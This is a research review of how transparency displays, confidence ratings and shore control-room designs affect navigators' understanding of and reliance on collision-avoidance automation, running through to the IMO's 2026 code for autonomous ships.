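*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators were asked to interpret the display of a collision and grounding avoidance system. The experiment used sixteen traffic situations at two levels of complexity. It also used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and task performance, including how long the navigators took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

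| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Worsened, except that transparency cancelled the effect on level 2 |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worsened |
| Time to understand the decision and plan | Longer when the display showed reasoning | Longer |

Navigators therefore understood more with the fuller displays and did not find the work more demanding. The study adds to the group's 2022 review, which included no experiments on ships.

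The reasoning layer seems to have mattered most in complex traffic. Complexity normally reduced level 2 awareness, which here included understanding why the system had chosen its manoeuvre, but transparency removed this disadvantage. This is probably because in open water a navigator can work out the reason from the COLREGs alone. When an obstacle blocks the obvious turn, the system may choose a manoeuvre that looks odd until the display shows what was in the way. Transparency didn't remove the effect of complexity on workload or on the time people needed.

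The main drawback of the reasoning layer is that it slows understanding, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to use it carefully in time-critical situations. How much the delay matters depends on the encounter. In the crossing example, each minute of delay before the 45-degree turn reduces the CPA by about 0.11 miles, so waiting ten minutes would cut it from 1.85 to 0.7. An extra 20 seconds of reading would reduce it by about 0.04 miles, which is a reasonable trade for noticing a mistake. But if someone were called to the screen a minute before the ship had to turn, those 20 seconds would take up a third of the time available.

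### A suggested route with no explanation

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), participants faced a deadline of that kind. Seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years at sea, acted as remote operators responsible for eight ships. They knew the ships' positions but not what was happening around the ships. When a ship sent an alert, the student went to a full bridge simulator and had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was necessary.

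The system showed only a suggested route, drawn as a dotted line on an ECDIS, the electronic chart that ships use. An experienced navigator had planned the routes in advance, so no real AI was involved. The autopilot followed the route unless the student intervened. In four of the eight scenarios the route was deliberately poor, though it would not have caused a collision.

The students rated the system on scales from 0 to 100 percent. On average, they gave it 60 for accuracy, 58 for trustworthiness, and 44 for how comfortable they were relying on it for critical decisions. They rated the importance of understanding its reasoning at 87, but their own understanding of how it formed its picture of the traffic at 40.

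When there was only one other ship, the students could usually work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of the seven found this much harder when the system was taking several ships into account, and most mentioned the same scenario. Two ships were approaching from starboard. The planned route passed behind the first and then turned to port to keep further from the second, but the dotted line appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The students misread the plan because the line showed exactly where the ship would go but not where the other two would be at each point along it.

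All seven students asked for a trial function that would fast-forward the encounter to show how it would end. Four wanted to know which COLREG rule the system had applied, and three wanted it to mark which ships it had taken into account. A later review of 100 studies on autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), recommends similar features, including CPA and TCPA indicators on the chart and a display that shows the rule behind each action.

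The experiment explored what navigators want, but it can't show whether they would make better decisions if they got it. Madsen and colleagues tested only one version of the display, and reported the students' ratings and comments but not how often the students overruled the four poor routes.

### Adding a preview of the encounter

A larger project then tested such additions. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025), Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe, designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Nautical students and licensed navigators used them in a simulator, and the researchers measured their awareness with SAGAT, the method that interrupts a scenario with questions.

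Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, which fits the students' request for a fast-forward function. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. In slides from a talk, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) summarised the work more favourably, listing better performance with the layers and improved level 3 awareness.

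These findings are compatible, because a simulation of the next ten minutes can help a supervisor understand what the system predicts while giving them less reason to make their own prediction. If the system has missed a ship, the simulation will leave it out too. It is also hard to tell whether a supervisor who accepts the system's plans is being passive or using good judgement unless some of the plans are wrong, as they were in the IMPACT experiments.

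### Explaining why one manoeuvre is better than another

When navigators judge a manoeuvre, they often have an alternative in mind and want to know why the system did not choose it. They may not need the system's full reasoning. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that answers this narrower question.

Their collision-avoidance software gives each possible manoeuvre a total cost and proposes the cheapest. The total is the sum of seven separate costs, which cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from what the ship was already doing. To compare the proposal with an alternative, the program:

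1. finds the costs on which the proposal does better;
2. picks the one with the largest difference;
3. converts it into something a navigator would recognise, such as a CPA in metres or the number of a COLREG rule.

In the crossing example, the explanation for turning 45 degrees instead of keeping course might be that the turn raises the CPA from 0.8 to 1.85 miles. This is short enough to read quickly, but it is one-sided. The program is designed to select only criteria on which the proposed maneuver does better, so the explanation leaves out any advantages of the alternative, such as keeping the ship closer to its route. A supervisor deciding whether to overrule the system would want to know the advantages of both options.

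Jose and colleagues showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters, each with a proposed manoeuvre, the original route and one alternative. All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. In an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three of the four declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a COLREG rule. They objected to the plan itself, and a clearer explanation of how the system scored manoeuvres would not have resolved this, because the system could not negotiate with other ships.

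The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were unsure whether they gave enough information to base a decision on. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer hardly looked at the explanations in the first, simple encounter because the drawn route was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The researchers suggest providing explanations on request, which fits van de Merwe's finding about complex traffic. The idea still needs testing, because the study collected opinions from only four people and had no comparison group.

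### What seafarers think of such assistants

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of a broader group, students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy, that ran from December 2025 to April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch (the officers in charge of navigation at a given time).

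Respondents first assessed still images of a developing encounter and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with advice from a "maritime assistant", which displayed scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision. The first scenario was clear-cut, and the second was more ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

Trust in the assistant was almost the same after both scenarios. Respondents tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable but were neutral about positive statements about it, so their attitude was closer to a lack of distrust than to confidence. Neither age nor experience at sea made a statistically significant difference. Most said they had not changed their intended action after seeing the advice.

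Most respondents had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and they had already reached the expected answer themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that seafarers ignore such advice. Because the assistant never made a mistake, the stable trust ratings also don't show whether trust was calibrated, which would require trust to fall after an error.

In written comments, some respondents thought the assistant would give young officers confidence or free up time for deeper analysis. Others feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. They also worried about faulty sensors, false GPS signals, extra alarms, and whether the assistant could handle a chain of encounters rather than a single one.

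### How far this resembles a real watch

Van de Merwe's participants were navigators working with familiar symbols and rules, so their results are a better guide to professional supervisors than those of most of the student experiments. But the experiment gave them encounters to interpret. On a real watch, hours may pass before anything needs attention, and the supervisor first has to notice that something does. The automation conundrum is largely about those hours, which the experiment's sixteen encounters did not include.

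A navigator responsible for a ship can correctly explain why the system is turning to starboard and still let it make a turn that is too small. The 2024 results show that transparency helped people understand the system, which they must do to overrule it at the right time, but the task did not require them to take control. Madsen's simulator came closer to requiring this, because the ship would carry out a poor plan unless the student stopped it.

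Real traffic also responds, and an officer on the bridge can look out of the window, call the other ship by radio and watch whether it alters course. In Jose and colleagues' videos, the other ships held their course whatever happened. The officers could pause and rewind, but they lacked the radar plotting tools and camera views they would normally use. The simulated vessel was also small, an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots. One officer remarked that comparing manoeuvres would matter more on a heavy ship, which turns slowly and cannot easily correct a bad choice.

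The perception layer, which lists detected objects and sensor status, has had the least realistic test. It would be most useful when a radar had failed or the software had missed a small boat, the kind of fault that the Antwerp respondents worried about. Van de Merwe and his colleagues left technical failures out of the traffic situations they designed. The extra symbols could still add clutter, but navigators had little chance to use them to spot an error that the other layers would have hidden.

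## The Caskade experiments: a decision aid that explains itself

The navigators in van de Merwe's experiment had to understand what a collision-avoidance system planned, but not decide whether to let it go ahead. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people that decision in a much simpler ship task. An aid called Caskade recommended a turn, and participants either made it or chose another. The researchers tried two kinds of explanation, a description before the task of the factors Caskade weighs and a confidence rating beside each recommendation.

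### Eight seconds to choose a turn

The participants were psychology students, who worked online for about 45 minutes. They learned a simplified version of the COLREGs rule for crossing encounters, in which the give-way ship passes behind the other, usually by turning right. Each encounter went like this:

1. The student's ship and one other ship moved across the screen for 16 seconds.
2. Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course.
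3. The student had eight seconds to pause the encounter and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. Changing speed was not possible, nor was correcting the turn later.
4. The ships moved for another six seconds, and the student received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules.

Of the 40 encounters, 32 required a turn. In the first experiment, Caskade recommended the better direction in 28 of these (87.5 percent). The students knew that Caskade was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

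Caskade compared the two directions by giving each one three penalties, between 0 and 1, and adding them up:

total penalty = safety + efficiency + rule

The safety penalty is lower for the turn that leaves more distance between the ships, the efficiency penalty is lower for staying near the original heading, and the rule penalty is lower for turning right. Suppose the penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 for a right turn and 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3 for a left turn. Caskade would recommend turning left, because the benefits to safety and efficiency slightly outweigh breaking the rule. A student who didn't know how Caskade worked could easily take this for a mistake.

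### Students preferred the rule to the aid

*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) had earlier found this problem with the same kind of task. People relied on the aid heavily but not completely, and followed it more readily when its advice agreed with the rules. According to Pharmer and colleagues' summary, participants followed the aid 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. They accepted 89 percent of its recommendations to turn right and 63 percent of those to turn left.

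Participants did worse when they rejected the aid's advice. The miss distance (the CPA after the turn) was more than twice as large when they followed it. After a rejection, the distance averaged only 17 pixels on the screen if the aid had recommended left and 13.5 if it had recommended right.

The researchers treat the aid's reliability, 87.5 percent, as the target for compliance, but this is a good target only if people reject only the wrong recommendations. Someone who followed a random 87.5 percent of the advice would choose the better direction about 78 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for someone who followed all of it. A student who can't tell good advice from bad should therefore always comply.

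### Explaining the aid before the task

In Experiment 1, the researchers told 72 students that Caskade considered safety, efficiency and the collision rules, but did not show them the scoring formula. They expected students to accept more left turns after learning that the aid had taken the rule into account.

| | Earlier study | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice that was correct | 87% | 87.5% | 75% |
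| Right-turn advice followed | 89% | 82% | 82% |
| Left-turn advice followed | 63% or 48% | 61% | 70% |
| Wrong advice followed | 85% | 68% | 57% |

The left and right figures for Experiment 1 cover correct advice only, while those for Experiment 2 cover all turn advice.

Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation worked, since compliance with left-turn advice rose from 48 to 61 percent and overall compliance with turn advice rose from 66 to 72 percent. But elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier rates as 63 and 71 percent, which would mean that compliance hardly changed. The earlier study contained two experiments, which might account for the two sets of numbers, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

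Even if compliance did rise, the explanation may not be the reason. The comparison is with different participants in an earlier study, and Pharmer and colleagues say the algorithm also changed, because it now included the collision rules. *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), a shorter report of the same experiment, also mentions added incentives. However, the second of Wickens and colleagues' experiments had already put efficiency and the rules into the algorithm, and participants' preference for advice that followed the rules was particularly strong there. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers would need to give two groups the same aid and scoring, and tell only one group what the aid weighs.

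The explanation also gave students no way to spot a particular mistake, and they could barely tell good advice from bad. They accepted 72 percent of correct turn advice and 68 percent of wrong advice, a d′ of only about 0.1. Participants who saw the agent's reasons in the first IMPACT experiment had a d′ of about 1.6, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

The evidence on safety is similarly mixed. When the advice was correct, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who rejected it. Pharmer and colleagues first report that safety improved on the earlier study, because miss distances after rejections were larger. This is odd evidence for the benefits of following the advice, since it comes from trials in which students rejected it. In their general discussion, they instead conclude that the predicted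 safety gain was not confirmed, because overall miss distances were equivalent. They suggest that Caskade may have been only slightly better than an unaided person, so following it more often would not help much.

Miss distance was also only one of the students' goals. When Caskade correctly recommended staying on course, students who turned anyway ended up about twice as far from the other ship, but they made an unnecessary manoeuvre.

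### Showing confidence during the task

In Experiment 2, all 56 students received the explanation beforehand, and half also saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. The researchers made the aid less reliable, with 24 of its 32 recommendations correct, and put most of its errors on the hardest problems.

| Measure | With confidence | Without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 76% | 75% |
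| Wrong advice followed | 61% | 51% |
| Trust, on a 10-point scale | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Miss distance when the advice was correct | 50 pixels | 48 pixels |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. Overall compliance was 75 percent with the display and 72 percent without it. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if the display had no effect on compliance as if it had one. For wrong advice, the ratio was only about two to one, so the display may still have made people somewhat more likely to accept mistakes. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) had already reported the main result from this experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

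One reason for the lack of benefit may be that the percentages didn't vary much. The last column below combines both groups.

| Problem | Trials | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Caskade was always right on easy problems and wrong on about two in five hard ones, but its stated confidence differed by no more than 15 points between the two. A student who took that confidence literally would have underestimated the aid's accuracy on easy problems and overestimated it on hard ones.

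There is also a more general difficulty. Suppose the aid is right with probability a, the person's own judgement is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether to turn left or right, the probability that the aid is right is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

This is above one half whenever a is greater than p. A lower confidence rating should therefore change the person's choice only if it falls below their own accuracy. On the hard problems, the two turns led to similar miss distances, so the students' own accuracy probably fell along with the aid's. Even when they knew the advice was doubtful, they may have had no better alternative.

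*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews other experiments with confidence displays, and their results are consistent with this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots dealing with icing were less likely to accept wrong advice when they could see the aid's current confidence. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so always doing the opposite of it was a good strategy, and some pilots reported doing so. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, and found no benefit from showing the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage.

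More accurate numbers might not have fixed Caskade's display. In the Western Australian experiment where the aid labelled its advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident, students learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 percent. The aid was that reliable, but the labels did not make students better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers had hoped that lower confidence would prompt students to check the aid's reasoning more carefully, but they found no sign that the confidence labels and the reasoning worked better together.

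Information about the aid's confidence may be more useful to someone who is too busy to check everything. The same paper describes studies by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms with several levels of likelihood worked better than on-off alarms. Participants in those studies had a second task at the same time, while the students using Caskade had only one ship to avoid.

### Why people followed the aid less on hard problems

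Compliance with Caskade's advice fell from 81 percent on easy problems to 64 percent on hard ones, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on it more when a problem was difficult. Some of this drop was appropriate, because the advice was wrong more often on hard problems.

The researchers think students learned from the feedback that Caskade made mistakes on hard problems, so they trusted and followed it less. They also suggest that students were overconfident about their ability to solve these problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. The students rated their trust only once, at the end, so there is no record of whether it fell on hard problems in particular.

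*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found the same pattern in a different task. Participants used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do at six inches or more. They followed the forecast least when it predicted close to six inches. Short suggests that people noticed how little room for error such a forecast left. Students in the ship task may also have felt freer to use their own judgement when neither turn looked clearly better.

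Pharmer and colleagues attribute the smaller miss distances on hard problems to lower compliance. But the average fell only from 50 pixels on easy problems to 46 on hard ones, and the geometry of the encounters also differed. Miss distance is also hard to interpret because students who followed Caskade's wrong advice passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. It is hard to see how the advice was wrong in any way that mattered for safety, and the paper does not explain this.

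### Trust ratings and what people do

In both experiments, students who said they trusted Caskade more also tended to follow it more, but the link was fairly weak. The correlation was 0.45 in Experiment 1, so trust accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in compliance. In Experiment 2 it was 0.59 with the confidence display and 0.67 without it, or about 35 and 45 percent of the variation. The short questionnaire used to measure trust at the end of a session is imprecise, which would lower these correlations somewhat.

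*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a wider review, supports the distinction. It found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as people's actual dependence on it. Pharmer and colleagues point out that other factors may separate the two. For example, a heavy workload may make people follow an aid more without trusting it more.

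If a study measures only trust, a popular display can seem useful when it is not. In Short's second experiment, with 163 participants, some forecasts came with the raw data used to calculate them, so that people could check for errors. The raw data increased trust but made people follow the forecast less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. About 84 percent preferred the forecasts with raw data, and most thought these were more accurate, although both kinds were equally reliable. Short suggests that people may have trusted the additional data more and the prediction less.

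### Which explanation, and when

An explanation before the task suits a misunderstanding that is likely to recur. If people reject every left turn because they think the aid doesn't know the rule, one sentence in training can correct this without taking time during an encounter. Pharmer and colleagues think it helps that the rule is yes-or-no, which people find easier to reason about than a trade-off between distance and efficiency. This is reasonable, but their experiments did not compare simple and complicated explanations.

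During the task, people need help with the current recommendation. Pharmer and colleagues suggest showing where each turn would lead or comparing the miss distances for left and right. If the screen showed that a right turn would miss by 20 pixels and a left turn by 50, a student could see why Caskade recommended breaking the rule. The student could also check the prediction against the ships' movements, which a confidence rating of 72 percent would not allow.

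Later experiments from the University of Western Australia also support giving people information about the decision itself. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), a more transparent display improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but feedback intended to calibrate their trust did not. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. However, the hostile-ship task showed that giving reasons doesn't always help.

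Pharmer and colleagues acknowledge that experienced navigators might use any of these explanations differently from students. These navigators might also have better reasons for refusing to turn left. On a real ship, the officer on the other vessel expects them to follow the COLREGs and may act on that expectation. Caskade's formula penalized breaking the rule, but it did not calculate how the other ship might respond to an unexpected turn.

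## The shore control room for unmanned ships

Developers of unmanned ships expect one operator to monitor several vessels from a control room ashore, with long periods when nothing needs attention and then a sudden alarm. Students in the Caskade experiments watched each encounter for 16 seconds before the aid gave its advice, but an operator ashore may not have been watching at all before the alarm. An explanation of the planned manoeuvre is useful only once the operator knows which ship raised the alarm, what is near it and how much time is left.

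### What a navigator loses ashore

An officer on the bridge feels the ship roll and vibrate, hears the engine and the wind, and can turn to see what is coming up astern. Man, Lundh and Porathe write that seafarers build a "ship sense" from such impressions and use it, mostly without putting it into words, to keep the ship in balance with its surroundings. An officer who feels the bow slamming into the waves may slow down before any instrument shows a problem.

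The officer on a ship's bridge also watches the traffic continuously. After following a fishing boat for ten minutes, the officer knows that it keeps turning back and forth, but a shore operator who has just switched to the ship's screen sees only the boat's present position and course.

Ashore, camera images, radar, electronic charts, engine readings and alarms have to make up for all this. Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* that equipment and habits that work well on a bridge may not work in a control room.

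### MUNIN's plan: six ships, ten minutes each

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), an EU project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed an early shore control centre for unmanned merchant ships. Thomas Porathe, who was responsible for the centre's design, describes a centre for about 100 ships in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022). It would have three control rooms, each staffed by six operators and a supervisor. On the open ocean, each operator would monitor six ships, spending ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each one to check its main readings. Operators would have fewer ships in busier waters.

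The figure of six ships came from this routine, not from a measured limit on how many a person can supervise. Each ship goes without a visit for 50 minutes of every hour, and at 12 knots it covers ten nautical miles in that time. A crossing encounter like the one worked through earlier, with 22 minutes to the closest point of approach, could begin and end between two visits, so the software has to detect encounters. The visits may still keep the operator familiar with each ship.

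Porathe has since argued that the number of ships per operator should vary with traffic, weather, the ship's technical condition and the operator's experience and workload. He thinks one person can safely watch several ships on a calm, empty sea, and that the harder problem will be keeping that person alert.

The project also built a prototype centre. MUNIN's *Human factors in remote monitoring and control* (2014) lists what the team wanted to measure with it: situation awareness with one vessel and with six, workload, the time an operator needs to understand a situation and be ready to act, and the operator's sense of control. Zhang and colleagues credit MUNIN with findings on operator workload and with display designs that it validated within the project. These results are weaker evidence than a trial with one person supervising six real ships.

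The findings on awareness were less encouraging. Later researchers cite MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf's *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015) as concluding that operators without ship sense would find it hard to understand a ship's situation. In 2018 Man and other colleagues published a study on the remote monitoring of six cargo ships. According to Saghafian and colleagues, participants used ordinary bridge equipment (electronic charts, radar and camera images) that had not been adapted for use ashore. This equipment reduced their awareness, slowed their decisions and made them more prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting what a system shows without checking it. They also had trouble verifying information and, with no specific regulations, disagreed about what counted as safe.

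### A display for someone who has not been watching

Porathe proposes a screen called the Quickly Getting into the Loop Display. It appears when a ship needs attention and keeps each kind of information in a fixed place, so operators can learn where to look.

His example is a ship approaching from port that should give way but has shown no sign of doing so. The operator's own ship is the stand-on ship, but it may act once the other is clearly failing to give way. A chime sounds and the operator sees:

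1. **A coloured border.** Yellow means information, orange a warning and red an alarm. Here it is orange, because the ship can deal with the problem itself.
2. **An icon at the top left showing the kind of problem.** For a close encounter, this is a drawing of the other ship that shows its type, its size and the angle from which someone on the bridge would see it. Other icons stand for a mechanical failure or a navigation hazard.
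3. **A countdown to the moment the ship will act,** as a number and a pie chart. It stands at 36 seconds.
4. **A weather symbol.** An eye shows whether it is day or night and how good visibility is, because a different collision rule applies in restricted visibility. Arrows show wind and current.
5. **A short text in three parts:** the problem, the rule that applies, and what the ship is about to do. The operator can order the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting.
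6. **A chart or camera view,** turned to match the ship's heading if the operator may have to steer.

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) adds alternatives that the operator can choose with a click. These include other manoeuvres for the operator's own ship and routes that the approaching ship might take. If the approaching ship's officer has just announced a turn by radio, the operator can click on that route to give the software this information for its planning.

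Porathe presented the display as a first sketch for later testing, so the 36 seconds in the example is not a recommended warning time. He expects that an operator who has been busy with another vessel will probably need minutes to understand the situation, and van de Merwe's navigators took longer to understand a plan when the display included the reasoning. The operator in the example might therefore still be reading when the ship began to turn. An earlier warning would help, but it would also interrupt the operator much more often, because many ships that are slow to give way do so in the end.

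The display also depends on the software detecting the problem, as Porathe acknowledges. If the software misses a small boat, no screen appears. If it misclassifies a trawler with its nets out as an ordinary motor vessel, the icon, the rule and the proposed manoeuvre may all be wrong but consistent with each other, which makes the mistake convincing. The camera view would then be the operator's best chance of catching it, which is a good reason to make the view large.

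### If nobody answers

In Porathe's design, when the countdown reaches zero, the ship always carries out the planned manoeuvre or goes into a fail-safe mode, even if the operator is busy, absent or disconnected. He insists that the automation must never disengage and leave the ship to someone unprepared.

But an automatic response can itself be dangerous. Porathe's example is the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost all engine power in a storm off the Norwegian coast in March 2019, with 1,373 people on board, after its generators shut down automatically because of low oil pressure. Sheltered water was about half an hour away, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power. Relying on the interim accident report, Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to defer the shutdown and risk the engines instead. Eighteen low-oil alarms had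 sounded that morning, each clearing within seconds, and he presumes that the engineers did not realise a sudden shutdown could follow. An alarm that included the words "engines may stop" would have been more informative than the oil level.

Sometimes the software will have no solution and will need the operator to decide. Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human actions cluster in these handovers and in emergencies. Porathe asks whether the operator should have six seconds or six minutes to respond. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 37 metres in six seconds and 1.2 nautical miles in six minutes.

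He suggests that the answer should depend on an "operator readiness level", which sets the longest time an operator may take to respond. An operator bringing one ship into port would be at high readiness, and one with six ships in mid-ocean would be at low readiness. Supervisors would mix the levels over a shift to vary the work. The software would take the current level into account. If the operator may need six minutes, the ship has to alert them at least six minutes before it runs out of safe options, or slow down to gain time.

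Porathe doubts that operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could take over a ship and steer it entirely by hand. He proposes that they set a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route, and keep a joystick for emergencies. Pressing a button on top of the joystick would suspend the automation.

Porathe thinks a mature ship should run automatically 99 percent of the time. If each of six ships needed its operator for the remaining 1 percent, at independent times, two or more would need help at once about 0.15 percent of the time, or about 42 seconds in an eight-hour watch. But a storm, lost satellite link or software fault that affected several ships could leave them all needing help at once, as the San Francisco blackout did with robotaxis.

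### What happens in simulators

The most direct evidence on how the number of ships per operator affects performance comes from a 2024 experiment by Erik Veitch and colleagues, which Saghafian and colleagues summarise. Thirty-two participants took control of simulated ships, and they performed worse when they supervised several vessels, had little time to react or had no decision support system. These results fit Porathe's emphasis on time and on a display that proposes an action, although the experiment did not test his display.

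Longer monitoring made the participants more bored but hardly affected their performance. They did better than the automation conundrum would predict, but people in an experiment expect something to happen, and an operator may not after several uneventful nights. Whether participants were navigators or gamers also made little difference. This may mean that the task required little seamanship, so the result is weak evidence that control rooms don't need any.

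In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, also in the review, one operator managed two vessels. Operators performed best at a moderate workload, so it may also be a mistake to give them too little to do. Experienced operators reported a lower workload but took longer, apparently because they were more cautious. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of how well someone handles a takeover.

In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues studied what operators need when the control room fails. At Japan's National Maritime Research Institute, three people took turns supervising a simulated 16.5-metre ship as it followed a route automatically. Partway through, the remote system broke down and the large front-view screen went blank. The researchers paused the simulation and asked the participant what they were paying attention to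 and what they planned to do. The participant then steered manually back towards the route, returned to automatic navigation once the screen had recovered, and faced a second breakdown.

An eye-tracker recorded how each participant divided their attention in the two parts of the run:

| Participant | Front view | Chart | Ship's speed, heading and rudder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, then 26% | 34%, then 52% | 32%, then 22% |
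| 2 | 92%, then 79% | 3%, then 12% | 3%, then 8% |
| 3 | 72%, then 73% | 15%, then 22% | 13%, then 5% |

Two of the three relied mostly on the screen that failed. All three looked at the chart more in the second part, perhaps because they had learned from the first breakdown to keep track of their position. When the researchers asked how to stay safe if the front view never came back, the answer was to centre the rudder and stop.

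Kawashima and colleagues also found faults in the control room. The chart was too far from the operator's seat, no screen showed the view astern, and the joystick was hard to use because it gave so little physical feedback. These findings are useful to a designer, but the study is a trial of a method, with three participants, none of them a professional navigator with long experience at sea. The researchers adapted SAGAT by stopping at planned moments and asking participants about their thinking, so they did not score how accurate their awareness was.

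NTNU's recent workstation, Prometheus, is meant to restore some of the lost ship sense. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, an article from a Norwegian industry network, describes how Alexey Gusev and colleagues developed it over seven rounds of design. They began with a single screen in a van and ended with a cockpit that has a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. The team tried it on *milliAmpere1*, a small autonomous ferry.

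The article reports substantially better awareness and lower mental load, but gives no participant numbers, scores or comparison condition, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Prometheus also mainly helps operators see the ship's surroundings, not what the automation is doing. A wide view helps someone steering one ferry, but someone overseeing six ships would still need to be told which one to look at and why.

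### What the international code asks for

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It covers cargo ships and is not mandatory. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that the code took effect on 1 July.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets out goals and leaves most of the design to the industry. For remote operations centres, its main recommendations are:

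| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Centres | Each centre holds a certificate for every ship it operates. |
| Displays | Operators can tell whether the connection is working, which systems they can control and from where, and when a ship has left the conditions it can safely handle. |
| Alarms | Each situation produces one alert if practicable, with enough information to understand the consequences. Operators can sort alerts by ship and pass some ships to a colleague. |
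| Handover | Only one location has control at a time, the ship and the centre both show which one it is, and operators have "ample time" to establish situation awareness. |
| Operator numbers | Each ship has its own staffing document, and a centre with several ships also needs an approved plan for sharing out the watches. |

Several of these provisions match Porathe's ideas. A ship that leaves the conditions it can safely handle should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined and assessed in advance, and it should be able to notify the remote operators. Operators should also have a simple, immediate way to override the navigation system. The recommendation on consequences addresses the weakness Porathe saw in the *Viking Sky*'s oil alarms.

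The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A government that has approved a centre for one ship may need to review its assumptions when the centre adds a second. This flexibility is sensible because the workload varies so much, but it means each government has to judge a company's staffing plan with little experimental evidence.

The code gives no figure for "ample time" either, and the phrase is hard to reconcile with another provision, that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over". An officer following a single ship could meet that standard, but an operator halfway through a ten-minute check on another vessel could meet it only if "prepared" allows for the minutes it takes to catch up. Under the code, watch duties should also keep operators attentive, but it doesn't specify how.

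The text is even broader on transparency. Software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, and operators should be able to interpret its output and check its decisions. Very different screens could meet this description. The most practical safeguard may be the recommendation that remote operators help test systems in realistic scenarios before certification, because such a test could show whether they understand an alarm in the time they have.

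The code has firmer rules on responsibility. Every ship has one human master at any time, who may work ashore only if no one is on board. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the international training convention requires of seafarers.

Governments will now gather experience with the code in a trial period before they make it binding. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee postponed the subject to the trial period and left the framework for the trial to its December 2026 session. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a target of July 2030 for adopting a mandatory code, which would come into force in January 2032. Several delegations thought that unrealistic and suggested 2036.

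## The Austin school bus: one question to a remote assistant

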